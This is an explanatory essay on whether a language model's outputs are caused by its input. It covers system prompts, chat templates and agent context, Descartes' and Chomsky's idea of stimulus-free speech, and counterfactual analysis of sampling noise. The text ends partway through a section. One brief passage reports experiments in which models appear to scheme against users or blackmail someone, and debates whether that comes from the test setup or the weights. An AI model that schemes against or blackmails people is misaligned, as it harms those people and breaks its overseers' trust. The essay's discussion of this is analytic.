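# Whether a language model's outputs are always caused by its input: stimulus-freedom and the role of system prompts

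## The question and the parts of a chat system

A language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing other text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. The question is whether the text a model receives always causes what it writes. The linguist Noam Chomsky, following Descartes, held that human speech is stimulus-free, meaning that a situation may prompt what a person says but does not cause it. The 2026 preprint *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* argues that language models are different, because whatever they write is a function of the input they receive. It applies the argument to language models on their own, to chatbots and to programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

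The word "input" is ambiguous. A person who types six words into a chat window will probably think of those words as the input, but the model may also have received several thousand words that other people wrote. Judging whether a model's input always causes its outputs first requires knowing what text reaches the model, where that text comes from, and what else affects the output.

### How a model continues a text

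Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the line "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight tokens, and both 2s have the number 17.

How the model processes those numbers depends on its weights, a very large set of other numbers set during training. *Creative Minds Like Ours?* (Carchidi, 2024) describes the usual training procedure. The model predicts the next token of a passage from the tokens before it, and a program compares the prediction with the training text and adjusts the weights accordingly. Repeating this over an enormous body of writing produces a base model, a language model trained only to continue text. In ordinary use, the weights then stay the same whatever a user types.

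The model also needs a context, which is all the text it receives when it computes its next token, whether or not the user can see it. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines context as "the set of tokens included when sampling". A prompt is the part of the context that someone supplies in order to get an output. From the context and the weights, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. The chosen token is added to the end of the context and the process repeats, once for each token in the reply.

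Few people use a base model. Companies train it further, on example conversations and often on people's judgements of its replies, until it behaves as an assistant. This training changes the weights, sometimes with large effects on the outputs, but the model's basic operation stays the same. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers from a company that distributes open models, states that models with or without chat training "continue a sequence of tokens".

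A conversation therefore has to reach the model as one long string, which the chat template produces. The template adds markers to show which text belongs to the system, the user or the assistant. Each model learns a convention for these markers in training. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were trained from the same base model with different markers, and says that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. The marker that opens the assistant's reply makes an answer the likely continuation. If the developer leaves it off, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

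The system's part of the context usually comes first. It holds the system prompt, which is text that a developer or operator supplies and the user usually doesn't see. Companies use different terms for this material. For gpt-oss, OpenAI splits it into a "system" message, which contains things like the model's identity and the date, and a "developer" message, which contains what most people mean by a system prompt. When instructions conflict, the system message takes priority over the developer message, which takes priority over the user's message.

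### One request in three systems

Suppose a user types "Suggest a name for my boat" and nothing else.

A base model receives only the user's 26 characters, though some systems add a marker for the start of a text. Nothing in the context identifies the words as a request or indicates that somebody else should speak next. The model might continue with "and win a weekend in Cowes", as if the words had opened a competition notice, or with a description of the boat, as if they had opened a post on a sailing forum. It might also produce a name. The user would be more likely to get a name by writing text that a name would naturally complete, such as "After a long argument the family painted a new name on the stern:".

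Now suppose that the same user types the same words into a chat assistant on a sailing magazine's website. The full context begins with a marker that opens the system message, followed by the text "You are the assistant of a sailing magazine. Keep a cheerful tone. Answer in no more than two sentences. Today is 5 December 2026." One marker then closes the system message and another opens the user's message, which reads "Suggest a name for my boat". The context ends with a marker that closes the user's message and one that opens the assistant's. The user wrote six of the thirty words and none of the markers.

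The magazine's system prompt is a simplified example. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the text that the company publishes for one of its models, is about 27,000 characters long in the version of 9 November, roughly a thousand times the length of the boat request. Some of its instructions could affect the form of a reply about boats, such as those to be brief and to ask no more than one question per response. Most of the text concerns other matters, such as children's medicine doses and how to help someone decide on a vote, but the model receives all of it anyway. Anthropic can also append a reminder to the user's message during a long conversation, so the user may not have written everything in that message.

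That text is part of the app, not the model. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that every conversation in the company's web, desktop and mobile apps begins with a system prompt, and that updates to this prompt do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' programs send text to the model. A developer who uses the API can write a different system prompt or leave it out, so the same weights may process the boat request after 27,000 characters of instructions or after none.

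The last case is an agent, a language model run in a loop so that it can use tools and read the results. A tool is an ordinary program, such as a search engine or a calculator. The model calls a tool by writing a line of text in an agreed format. The surrounding software recognises the line, runs the program and adds the result to the context. The magazine's assistant, for example, might have a tool that searches a register of boats. The table shows what the model has received just before it writes its next words, leaving out the markers between the pieces.

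| Text in the context, in order | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| You can use the tools listed below to answer the user. | The company that supplies the model |
| search_register: takes a boat's name and returns the number of boats registered under it. | The magazine's developer |
| You are the assistant of a sailing magazine. Keep a cheerful tone. Answer in no more than two sentences. Today is 5 December 2026. | The magazine |
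| Suggest a name for my boat | The user |
| A seabird would suit. Check that Kittiwake is not too common. | The model, as reasoning that the user may never see |
| search_register, name: Kittiwake | The model |
| Boats registered: 212 | The register |

The user's share has fallen to six of the seventy-two words, and the model has written fourteen. Something close to the first row happens in practice. When a developer supplies tools through Anthropic's API, Anthropic's software builds a special system prompt from the company's standard wording, the tool definitions and the developer's own instructions, so part of the text comes from neither the developer nor the user. The reasoning in the fifth row also stays in the context, at least with gpt-oss. OpenAI tells developers to pass it back to the model with the tool's result, and normally to drop it once the model has given its final answer.

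With 212 Kittiwakes on the register, the model may try another name, and each attempt adds more text before the user reads a word.

An agent's input contains much more text that the user didn't write. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a session with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, using representative figures. Before the user types anything, 7,850 tokens have loaded without appearing on the screen. They include a system prompt of 4,200 tokens, 1,800 tokens of project instructions, and notes the agent saved from earlier sessions. The user's request to fix a login fault adds 45 tokens. The agent then opens four files and runs a search. By the time it begins to explain the fault, the listed items total about 16,000 tokens, and the user's request is less than a third of one percent of that total.

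Those figures somewhat understate the user's contribution. The user may have written the project instructions and a smaller file of personal preferences at an earlier date, and the user's request led the agent to the files it opened. Still, a person watching the screen sees only a fraction of what the model receives. Anthropic says the context includes "content that never appears in your terminal", the text window in which the user works.

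### Why the answer matters

Whether a language model's outputs are always caused by its input affects whether it can count as a speaker. Carchidi holds that a language user produces words that fit the situation without being caused by it, and that models fail this condition because internal and external stimuli control what they write. On that view, nobody suggested the name Kittiwake, however good it is. Passing the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, would not change this, since the machine has no choice about whether to take part. The argument depends on its premise about causes. Someone who rejects that premise might still deny that models are speakers, for example because they doubt that a model grasps what its words mean, but that separate argument would need its own evidence.

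The answer also affects how much of a model's behaviour companies should attribute to the system prompts they write. When Anthropic assessed its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found that their responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects, and that child safety could be improved. It largely addressed both by updating its chat app's system prompt. These updates changed the text the models receive but not their weights, so they don't help developers who use the same models without that text.

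Outsiders often cannot check such things because they do not have the text of the system prompt. Anthropic publishes only one version of the core system prompt for its current models, and it applies to some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search use unpublished versions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who welcomes the publication of the chat prompts, notes that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code. An outside reader can therefore learn the length of the system prompt in the 16,000-token session above but cannot read it in any official source.

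A test result describes a model's behavior in a particular context. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the chat app, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. Both results are correct, but a reader who saw only one would get a wrong idea of how the model behaves in the other setting.

*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* draws a stronger conclusion about experiments in which models appear to scheme against their users or to blackmail someone. According to the preprint, the behaviour is a function of the testing environment, and what the researchers call misalignment is a malfunction. Some readers instead take the results as signs of what a model is inclined to do. Either way, a company deciding whether to release the model still has to find out how much of the blackmail came from the tester's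 text and how much from the weights. The company can delete an instruction that led to the blackmail, but a tendency in the weights may show up again under quite different instructions.

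## What would count as stimulus-free speech

The claim that language models lack a freedom human speakers have requires an account of that freedom. The usual account begins in 1637, when René Descartes asked how to tell a human being from a machine that looked exactly like one.

### Descartes's test and Cordemoy's addition

Descartes thought that the parts of a thing, and the contact between them, explain almost everything it does. According to Chomsky (2009), in *Creative aspect of language use*, a chapter of *Cartesian Linguistics* that first appeared in 1966, Descartes regarded animals as automata and thought the human body mostly worked the same way. He made an exception for speech, because people form new statements that express new thoughts and suit new situations.

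In the *Discourse on the Method*, Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words, even in response to what somebody did to it. It might ask what you wanted if you touched it in one place, and cry out that you were hurting it if you touched it in another. But he could not conceive of a machine that would arrange its words in different ways to give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said in its presence. He added that even the dullest people can do that, so the test doesn't depend on eloquence or learning.

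Descartes held that anything that passed his test had a mind, by which he meant an immaterial soul. In a passage quoted in *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled*, Chomsky compares the test to litmus paper, which detects whether a liquid is acid. Turing instead meant his test, a game of conversation, to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he thought too meaningless to discuss.

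The French philosopher Géraud de Cordemoy extended Descartes's test in 1668. He thought that merely producing words proved little, and looked at how a speaker used them. Carchidi quotes the conditions under which Cordemoy would accept that another body had a mind like his own. Its signs would have "no respect at all to the state they are in". They would agree with the signs he used for his own thoughts, and would give him new ideas related to something already in his mind. Its signs and his would also follow on from each other, as remarks do in a conversation.

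Read literally, Descartes's sentence requires varied and fitting answers to whatever anyone says. It does not require that the answers be free of causes, because Descartes assumed that no mechanism could produce them. Carchidi finds a requirement of freedom in Descartes's phrase about declaring our thoughts, which he takes to mean speaking of one's own volition. That reading is reasonable, but Cordemoy's first condition states the requirement much more plainly. Language models now give varied and fitting answers to almost anything a person types, so anyone who wants to deny that they speak as people do has to rely on the requirement of freedom.

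Chomsky connects this freedom with Descartes's view of the will. In an essay in the magazine Inference, he writes that a machine may be impelled to act in a certain way but cannot be inclined to, while with human beings "it is often the reverse". He also quotes Descartes as saying that when we affirm or deny something the intellect presents to us, our inclinations are such that we do not feel that any external force determines us. This claim is only about what people feel, and they could be wrong that nothing external determined what they said.

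### Three features that have to occur together

From Descartes, Cordemoy and later writers in the same tradition, Chomsky drew three features of ordinary speech, which Carchidi sets out one by one.

Stimulus-freedom rests on the difference between eliciting a remark and causing it. Suppose a friend asks how the concert was. The question elicits your answer, because without it you might have talked about something else or kept quiet. But you could have praised the cellist, complained about the seats, changed the subject or shrugged. When a doctor taps below your kneecap, you have no such alternatives, so we say the tap causes the kick. Bodily states don't determine what we say either. A hungry person may mention it, ask the time or admire the smell from the kitchen. Chomsky contrasts human speech with animal communication, which he regards as bound to stimuli.

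Unboundedness means that a speaker can produce endlessly many different messages from a finite stock of words. It concerns what people are able to say, so it is consistent with most people repeating stock phrases for much of the day.

Appropriateness is harder to define. Chomsky explains it in terms of the other people present, who recognise a remark as fitting, might have said something similar themselves, and find that it brings to mind thoughts like the speaker's. If speech is stimulus-free, "appropriate" cannot mean "caused by the circumstances". The philosopher James McGilvray also rules out defining it as "serving a set goal". Chomsky calls the remaining relation obscure, and the definition mostly lists what appropriateness is not. In practice, the only test is whether other speakers find a remark fitting.

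Each feature is easy to get without the others. Someone who picked words from a dictionary by throwing dice would produce endless strings that did not depend on the situation, but nobody would find them fitting. Descartes's touch machine says something suitable each time, but it has only a handful of phrases, and each is triggered by a particular touch. A traveller who knows twenty sentences from a phrasebook may use them freely and aptly but be unable to say anything that isn't in the book.

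Speech with all three features is puzzling because it seems neither determined nor random. Carchidi quotes the philosopher John Collins, who writes that it is as if the speaker had "harnessed randomness" in a meaningful way. Carchidi also reports that linguists in Chomsky's tradition do not usually expect a scientific explanation of this combination.

### Chomsky's argument against Skinner

Much of the case for stimulus-freedom comes from an attack on the opposite view, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner defended in *Verbal Behavior* (1957). He wanted to predict and control what people say by observing and changing their physical surroundings. Chomsky (1959) points out in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* that many psychologists study how behaviour depends on circumstances. Skinner made the bolder claim that what people say depends almost entirely on present stimuli and past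 rewards, and that the speaker contributes almost nothing.

Skinner's evidence came from animals. He put a rat in a box with a bar that released a food pellet. If the bar worked only while a light was flashing, the rat learned to press it only then. Skinner called the light the occasion for the response, and kept the word "elicit" for reflexes, in which a stimulus produces a reaction automatically. (Carchidi uses "elicit" for the weaker relation between an occasion and a response, which is nearly the opposite of Skinner's usage.) In such experiments, "stimulus" and "response" have fairly clear meanings, because the experimenter chooses the light, switches it on and counts the presses.

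Chomsky argues that outside the Skinner box, the psychologist has to choose between two definitions of a stimulus. If a stimulus is any physical event that a creature can react to, then nobody has shown that behaviour follows laws, because attention, volition and caprice have an overwhelming influence on it. If a stimulus is only an event that is related by a law to some response, then behaviour follows laws by definition, but most of what people do no longer counts as behaviour. Skinner had adopted the narrow definition in an earlier book, but in *Verbal Behavior* he applied the word to almost anything a person might say.

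Chomsky's best-known example is a painting. Skinner held that when someone looks at a picture and says "Dutch", extremely subtle properties of the picture control the response. Chomsky points out that the viewer might instead say that the picture is tilted or clashes with the wallpaper, or might ask, "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Suppose two friends are standing in front of a Dutch landscape with a lake in it, and one of them asks this question.

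Skinner's theory requires a stimulus that controls the friend's remark. The painting as a whole can't be that stimulus, because it would have been the same if the friend had said "Dutch". So the theorist has to choose one property of the painting, perhaps the way the lake recalls last summer. But the theorist picks that property only after hearing the remark, and would have picked the angle of the frame if the friend had said "Tilted". Some property will match whatever the friend says, because we can name as many properties as we have descriptions, so the theory predicts nothing. The experiment with the rat, by contrast, could have failed. If the rat had pressed the bar as often in the dark, we would have known that the light did not control its pressing.

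Another problem is that the property the theorist has chosen depends on the viewer's memory, because a painting recalls last summer's camping trip only for someone who went on it. Chomsky writes that stimuli have been "driven back into the organism". Skinner had set out to replace talk of memories and thoughts with talk of physical surroundings, but this explanation still relies on memory and calls it a stimulus.

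Absent objects raise a similar problem. Skinner took a proper noun to be a response under the control of a particular person or thing. Chomsky replies that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without either of them ever having stimulated him. Elsewhere Skinner says that a stimulus controls a response in the sense that its presence makes the response more likely. But people are not more likely to say someone's full name when that person is facing them. Chomsky concludes that "control" here is a misleading substitute for the ordinary word "refer".

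This is a strong argument against Skinner, but it doesn't show that speech has no causes, and in 1959 Chomsky didn't claim that it did. He wrote that predicting the behaviour of a complex organism or machine would naturally require knowing its internal structure as well as its stimuli. He didn't object to trying to describe how responses depend on a creature's whole history of inputs, and he thought that the factors Skinner left out were "no doubt, amenable to scientific study".

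Chomsky makes a stronger claim in his later work. *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* quotes him as writing in 1994 that we have little reason to believe that normal behaviour is caused, "at least in any known sense of the term". It also reports, following McGilvray, that Chomsky treats "stimulus-free" and "uncaused" as synonyms. The argument about the painting supports only the claim that speech is stimulus-free.

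### Three senses of "caused by the situation"

When people say that a situation caused a remark, they may mean any of three things. The table lists them and shows how each applies to the friend's remark about camping.

| Name | What it claims | Applied to the painting |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger sense | The situation set the speech going. | Without the painting, the friend would have said nothing just then. |
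| Content sense | The situation fixed what the speaker said. | With the friend's memories and mood as they were, the painting left only this remark open. |
| Law sense | A law would have let us predict the remark. | Someone could have named the relevant features beforehand and worked out the remark from a general rule. |

A situation can cause speech in one of these senses without causing it in the others. When wedding guests shout "Speech!" at the groom, they trigger a speech without determining any of its words. A talkative person in front of the painting would have said something anyway, so the painting may affect what they say without triggering their speech. Causes may also determine an event that nobody can predict, as a croupier's throw may determine where a roulette ball lands.

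The content sense needs the most care because a stimulus can influence what someone says without fixing it. A painting of a bowl of lemons would probably not have reminded the friend of camping, so the painting of the lake did influence the remark. To learn whether it fixed the remark, we would have to put the same friend, in exactly the same state, in front of the same painting many times and see whether the remark ever changed. We can't do this with a person, but engineers can reset a computer program and run it again.

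Stimulus-free speech can still be caused in the trigger sense, since everyone agrees that situations prompt people to talk. Chomsky's argument against Skinner concerns the law sense. Calling speech "uncaused" also denies that it is caused in the content sense, and Chomsky's argument is not enough to support that denial.

### Productivity and creativity

The philosopher Richard McDonough defined productivity as the power to combine given elements into new structures according to a system of rules. For example, a single rule of English lets us turn "It is raining" into "Ann thinks that it is raining", then "Ben says that Ann thinks that it is raining", and so on without end. A short computer program could print such sentences indefinitely, and every one would be new, but nobody would think the program was telling them about Ben.

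Creativity, as Chomsky and Carchidi use the word, is the free and fitting use of such a capacity. It has little to do with art or originality. Asking a neighbour whether the bins go out tonight is creative if the speaker was free to say something else and the remark fits the situation. A brilliant result might not count if whatever produced it lacked that freedom, which is why Carchidi classes language models' mathematical discoveries as productivity rather than creativity.

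Descartes could not separate productivity from the creative use of language, because nobody then could explain how a finite body might produce an unlimited variety of sentences. The mathematics of computation changed that in the 1930s, when Alan Turing showed that a single machine could compute any computable sequence. Linguists could then study productivity as the work of a finite system in the brain, and they set aside the question of how people use that system. Asoulin (2013), in *The Creative Aspect of Language Use and the Implications for Linguistic Science*, quotes Chomsky's 1964 statement that creative use is the "central fact" that any significant theory of language must address. Yet the theories that followed mostly explain what makes creative use possible. Carchidi defends this as a deliberate lowering of expectations, meant to open at least part of the problem to scientific study.

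McDonough also proposed a way to tell machines from creative beings, which *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* adopts. He argued that an engineer's account of a machine's internal workings is enough to explain its output, however clever. This is true even of machines that react to events, such as a guided missile, because an engineer can trace the whole process by which data from the target change its course. In people, by contrast, intelligent behaviour does "not seem to vary with the physical parameters in our environment", so no such account would be enough.

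This way of telling them apart assumes that nobody will ever explain human speech the way an engineer explains a missile, and McDonough's opponents reject that assumption. The distinction between productivity and creativity does not depend on who is right. Even if speech were entirely mechanical, being able to form sentences would still differ from using that ability to say something suitable to a neighbour.

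### Whether human speech meets the standard

Chomsky, McGilvray and Collins hold that ordinary human speech is stimulus-free, because nobody has identified a set of stimuli from which to predict what people say. People do explain one another's remarks. If a friend looking at a painting of a lake mentions a camping trip, we might say the lake looked like the one they had camped beside. McGilvray argues that such an explanation interprets an event as part of a pattern, which is different from the causality of a serious theory. Collins calls such causes "putative" at best. If the friend had said something else, we would have found an equally good explanation for that, and if the friend had said nothing, we could just as easily have called the painting a "stimulus".

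They add that speech cannot be random, because people in conversation keep finding words that bring their thoughts together, which Collins calls a "meeting of minds". A jumble of accidental factors would be unlikely to do this so reliably. On this view, human speech is neither determined nor random. McGilvray concludes that a mind that is creative in this sense has free will.

The first part of this case establishes freedom in the law sense, at least for now, but leaves the content sense open, as the roulette ball example shows. The claim about randomness also has a gap. If someone thought of five suitable remarks and picked one at random, the choice would be both unpredictable and appropriate, so a remark can fit the situation even if chance helped produce it.

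The philosopher Georges Rey rejects this whole account, writing in a 2020 passage quoted by Carchidi that people are "every bit as 'compelled' as the state and motions of any machine". Carchidi replies that Rey assumes what he ought to prove, since the dispute is about whether human behaviour is caused in any meaningful sense. Carchidi also objects that Rey's view doesn't explain why people and machines, if equally compelled, seem to relate so differently to their surroundings.

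Rey could reply to the second point that people and machines may seem different only because we know what goes into a machine, since we put it there, and know very little about the state of another person's brain. Carchidi's first answer, that Rey has not shown that causes fix what people say, is better, but it also applies to Chomsky, who has not shown that they don't.

A more common objection is that speech has causes, but too many for anyone to trace. We can't predict the path of a leaf in the wind either, but we don't conclude that the leaf is free. Carchidi replies that this again assumes that a complete set of causes exists, and that complexity might explain why we can't predict a remark, but not why the remark suits the occasion. A speaker could say endlessly many things and regularly picks one of the few that others find fitting, whereas a leaf's path isn't adapted to the people watching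 it. Carchidi adds that even a complete map of the bodily processes involved in speaking and listening would show only which mechanisms make creative speech possible.

The comparison with leaves still shows that something can be unpredictable and yet caused, which is what its defenders need. Carchidi is right that it doesn't explain why remarks fit their occasions, but to conclude from this that speech is uncaused, one would have to show that no causal process could produce such a fit. Carchidi says only that appropriateness is "difficult to square with causality", partly because speakers cannot specify in advance the effect their words will have.

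Potter and Mitchell, who write about causation in neuroscience, take a third approach. In 2025 work that Carchidi discusses, they propose a wider notion of cause that extends over time and includes what a creature's brain states mean to it. On this account, the memory of the lake helped to cause the friend's remark because of its content. Carchidi answers that this describes speech without explaining it, because it relies on a person who is already using language. Carchidi adds that it risks making "cause" a name for whatever accounts for intelligent behaviour, and turning causes into reasons. Carchidi allows that someone may speak of "person-causation", but says this gives up the kind of explanation a mechanist wanted.

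Potter and Mitchell say that the speaker's own memories and meanings were among the causes of the remark. They do not say that the painting compelled it, and the title of another paper they wrote with a third author states that the universe is not deterministic. Carchidi would describe the same facts as a person speaking for reasons, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether the word "cause" should apply to those memories and meanings.

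Carchidi grants that a scientific explanation of ordinary speech is possible, though it is uncertain whether anyone will find one or whether it would fit our present ideas of causality. The claim that human speech is uncaused therefore describes how things appear now, and new evidence could overturn it.

### A proposed mechanism for creative speech

Some researchers think that language models have already begun to supply such evidence. Chomsky has written that we understand no better than Descartes did how people say new and fitting things that no stimulus controls, and he thinks science may never find out. In July 2026, three researchers at the University of Michigan challenged this in a commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They hold that language models are the first viable scientific models of key aspects of creative language use, since researchers can examine how these human-built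 systems produce fluent text that suits its context.

The commentary names four mechanisms that probably matter. Models encode an enormous number of features, which are internal patterns that register shades of meaning and small differences between contexts. Even fairly small models seem to have millions. Attention then amplifies the parts of the context that bear on the next word. Because a model produces text one token at a time, it can build sentences that nobody has written before. Reinforcement learning, training in which feedback on a model's outputs changes its weights, makes those outputs better suited to people's goals. On this account, earlier conversation programs failed because they had far too few features to distinguish situations in enough detail.

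The three researchers acknowledge that models differ from human speakers, for example in having trouble with irony and indirect requests, and regard these differences as problems for further research. They cite a 2023 study for the differences, which is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Carchidi had argued the opposite in 2024, claiming that models do not reproduce creative language use and do not help explain how people manage it.

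The commentary weakens one argument for uncaused speech. If a mechanism can fit new sentences to new situations, then speech can be both appropriate and caused, at least as far as other people's judgements of fit can show. Descartes's reason for thinking that speech required a soul also loses its force. McGilvray would object that this is the wrong kind of fit, since appropriateness was never supposed to mean responding to circumstances as a mechanism does. But the people who judge a remark hear only the remark, so they cannot tell which kind of fit it has.

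The four mechanisms account for endless novelty and appropriateness, but not for stimulus-freedom, because none of them makes a model's words independent of its context. Attention makes the output depend on the context in finer detail. The two linguists whose article prompted the commentary welcomed it, and suggested that saying the right thing may come down to saying the right thing "conditioned on" some state of the world outside language. That is close to the causal reading of appropriateness that McGilvray rejects.

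The value of the commentary depends on whether human speech really is stimulus-free. If it is, the commentary explains two features of human speech but omits the one Cordemoy put first. If human speech only seems stimulus-free because we cannot trace its causes, the commentary may have omitted nothing, and a model's dependence on its context would not by itself distinguish the model from a human speaker.

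## How much of an output comes from the context, the weights and chance

Engineers can rerun a language model on their own machines with one sentence of the context missing, with different weights, or with the same random numbers as before, which nobody can do with the friend's remark about camping. They can then investigate which causes of a particular reply mattered, though the results need careful interpretation.

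### The formula and the test

We can write a model's output *y* as

*y* = *f*(context, weights, noise)

where the noise is whatever settles the choice of a token once the model has computed the probabilities. The function *f* includes the software's settings. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, use nearly the same equation to explain why AI agents behave differently from one run to the next. If we leave the noise open, the context and the weights give only a set of probabilities. If we fix the noise as well, they give a single text.

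The noise usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an ordinary algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a stream of numbers that look random. Two copies of a model with the same weights, context and seed will write the same text, provided that their hardware does the arithmetic in the same way. (Whether chance of any kind could amount to freedom is a separate question.)

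Because the model writes one token at a time, the probability of a whole reply is a product:

P(*y* | context) = P(*y*₁ | context) × P(*y*₂ | context, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | context, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The upright bar means "given", and the weights are the same throughout. Suppose each word is one token, and the sailing magazine's assistant starts its reply with "Call" 50% of the time, follows that with "her" 80% of the time, and follows "Call her" with "Kittiwake" 10% of the time. The probability of "Call her Kittiwake" is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 4%. Every factor after the first depends on the model's own earlier words, so an early difference tends to cause more differences later. If each token had a 99% chance of staying the same after a change to the prompt, a 100-token reply would stay the same only about 37% of the time.

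In a counterfactual test, we change one cause, hold the rest fixed, and check whether the output differs. To test the context, we compare *f*(context, weights, noise) with *f*(other context, weights, noise). Researchers test the weights in the same way. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gives a small and a larger Llama model the same noise, so that chance does not add to the differences between them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) presents a method for inferring noise that would have produced an existing text, then using that noise to generate the text again with an altered model.

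Several causes can pass this test at once. The name Kittiwake might have been different with another prompt, other weights or another random number. If so, it makes no sense to say that a third of the name came from each, just as it makes no sense to say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

### Two prompts and one random number

Suppose a model has only three tokens to choose from, and under prompt A it gives them the scores 2, 1 and 0. To turn scores into probabilities, the software raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three. Here the results are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Under prompt B, the first two tokens swap scores.

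The software now draws one random number between 0 and 1. Under prompt A, a number below 0.665 gives the first token, a number from 0.665 to 0.910 gives the second, and anything higher gives the third. Under prompt B, the cutoff between the first and second tokens drops to 0.245, and the third token's range stays the same. The prompts therefore give different tokens only when the number falls between 0.245 and 0.665, which happens in 42% of draws. In the other 58%, both prompts give the same token.

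Changing the prompt changes the token if the random number is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8, because both prompts then give the second token. So whether an edit to the prompt affects the output can depend on chance.

The figure also depends on the temperature, a number the software divides the scores by before converting them to probabilities. A high temperature evens out the probabilities and a low one concentrates them on the highest-scoring tokens, so the prompt changes the result more often at low temperatures. The two prompts give the same token in 80% of draws at a temperature of 2, but in only 25% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the software almost always picks the highest-scoring token, which is the first token for prompt A and the second for prompt B.

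### What it means to hold chance fixed

The 58% also depends on how we model the noise. If we list the tokens in the order first, third, second and assign the intervals again, the agreement falls to 49%, although each prompt still gives each token as often as before. We could also arrange the intervals so that the two prompts never give the same token, and 58% is the highest agreement that any arrangement can produce.

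Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, studied how a model's story about a Captain Lyra would have gone if the model had named her Maeve. Running the model again with the new name would not show this, because the new run would also use new random numbers. Reusing the seed may not be enough if the two inputs differ in length. They used the Gumbel-max method, in which the software draws a separate random number for every possible token from the Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve. It adds each number to that token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is then picked with exactly its usual probability. To generate the story with the new name, the software keeps the same random numbers and changes only the scores. When this method is applied to the three tokens above, the two prompts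 produce the same token in 55% of draws.

Chatzi and colleagues like this method because it can replace the observed token only with one whose probability has grown by a larger factor. Suppose prompt A happened to produce the second token, and prompt B raises only that token's probability. Under Gumbel-max, the second token must then stay. The drawback, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out, is that the observed token is always more likely in the imagined case than it would be under the new prompt alone.

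In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), Beckers objects to the whole approach, arguing that a language model, as its makers intend it, supplies probabilities and the token is then picked at random. What the model would have written under prompt B is therefore a fresh draw, and the token it produced under prompt A gives no information about that draw. On this account, the agreement in our example is only 33%.

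| Token that came out under prompt A | Same token under B, one random number | Same token under B, Gumbel-max | Same token under B, fresh draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 37% | 37% | 24% |
| Second | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Third | 100% | 70% | 9% |
| All draws together | 58% | 55% | 33% |

Beckers has several objections to Gumbel-max. It requires a particular way of picking tokens, which most commercial services don't offer. Many other noise models would also favour the actual token, and they can differ widely on what the model would have written. Favouring the actual token can also lead to odd results. If a model picks evenly among 1,000 answers whatever the prompt, a rule that favours the actual answer implies that a different prompt would certainly have led to the same answer, while a fresh draw would match it one time in a thousand. Beckers doesn't recommend following the real random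 number generator either. If the software took its seed from the clock, what the model "would have written" would depend on when we imagine the new prompt arriving.

Beckers is right that the probabilities alone don't determine what the model would have written on a particular occasion. A company that logged its random seeds could establish this, but only for its own software. Comparing rates of agreement shows how far a model depends on its prompt without having to settle what the random draw would have been. Two fresh runs of prompt A give the same token 51% of the time, while a run of prompt A and a run of prompt B agree 33% of the time. The drop from 51% to 33% is due to the prompt.

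### How much creative answers vary

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, a standard creativity exercise. They wrote ten versions of the prompt and ran each version 100 times on each model, which produced 12,000 replies. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each reply. They then estimated how much of the variation in both measures came from each source.

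| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Particular pairings of prompt and model | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model | 11% | 34% |

The prompt's share here reflects only the differences between ten versions of the same task. One was a plain instruction, and five added something to it, such as an example, advice to avoid generic ideas, or the statement "You are the most creative person on the planet". The other four made small changes to the plain version, such as rewording it or adding spelling mistakes, and scored about the same. If one of the ten had asked for the capital of France, the prompt's share would have been far larger. The low figure for the number of ideas has a similar explanation, since no version said how many to give.

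The 41% and 51% attributed to the "model" include the effects of its weights together with each company's default settings, its servers and any system prompt built into its service. The variation between repeated runs may include changes on the companies' servers as well as sampling. The effect of a prompt also depended on the model. Grok 4.1 came first when prompted to be the most creative person on the planet and fell as low as eleventh on other versions of the prompt, whereas Gemini 3 Pro was always first or second.

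These percentages describe differences across thousands of replies. They don't show how much of any single reply came from each source. They also depend on what the researchers measured. One version of the prompt told the models not to use colons, and 99.99% of the resulting ideas contained none. The instruction almost completely determined colon use, but the ideas themselves still varied from run to run.

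Raising the temperature adds variety but little novelty. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) asked a Llama 2 model to write a story 100 times at each of seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Higher temperatures went with slightly more novelty and moderately more incoherence, but did not lead to very different kinds of story. The study used only one old model and one prompt, but its result fits the formula, in which the noise only picks among continuations that the context and weights have already made likely or unlikely.

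### Different answers with sampling switched off

At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token and uses no random number. The same context and weights should then always give the same text, but in practice they often don't.

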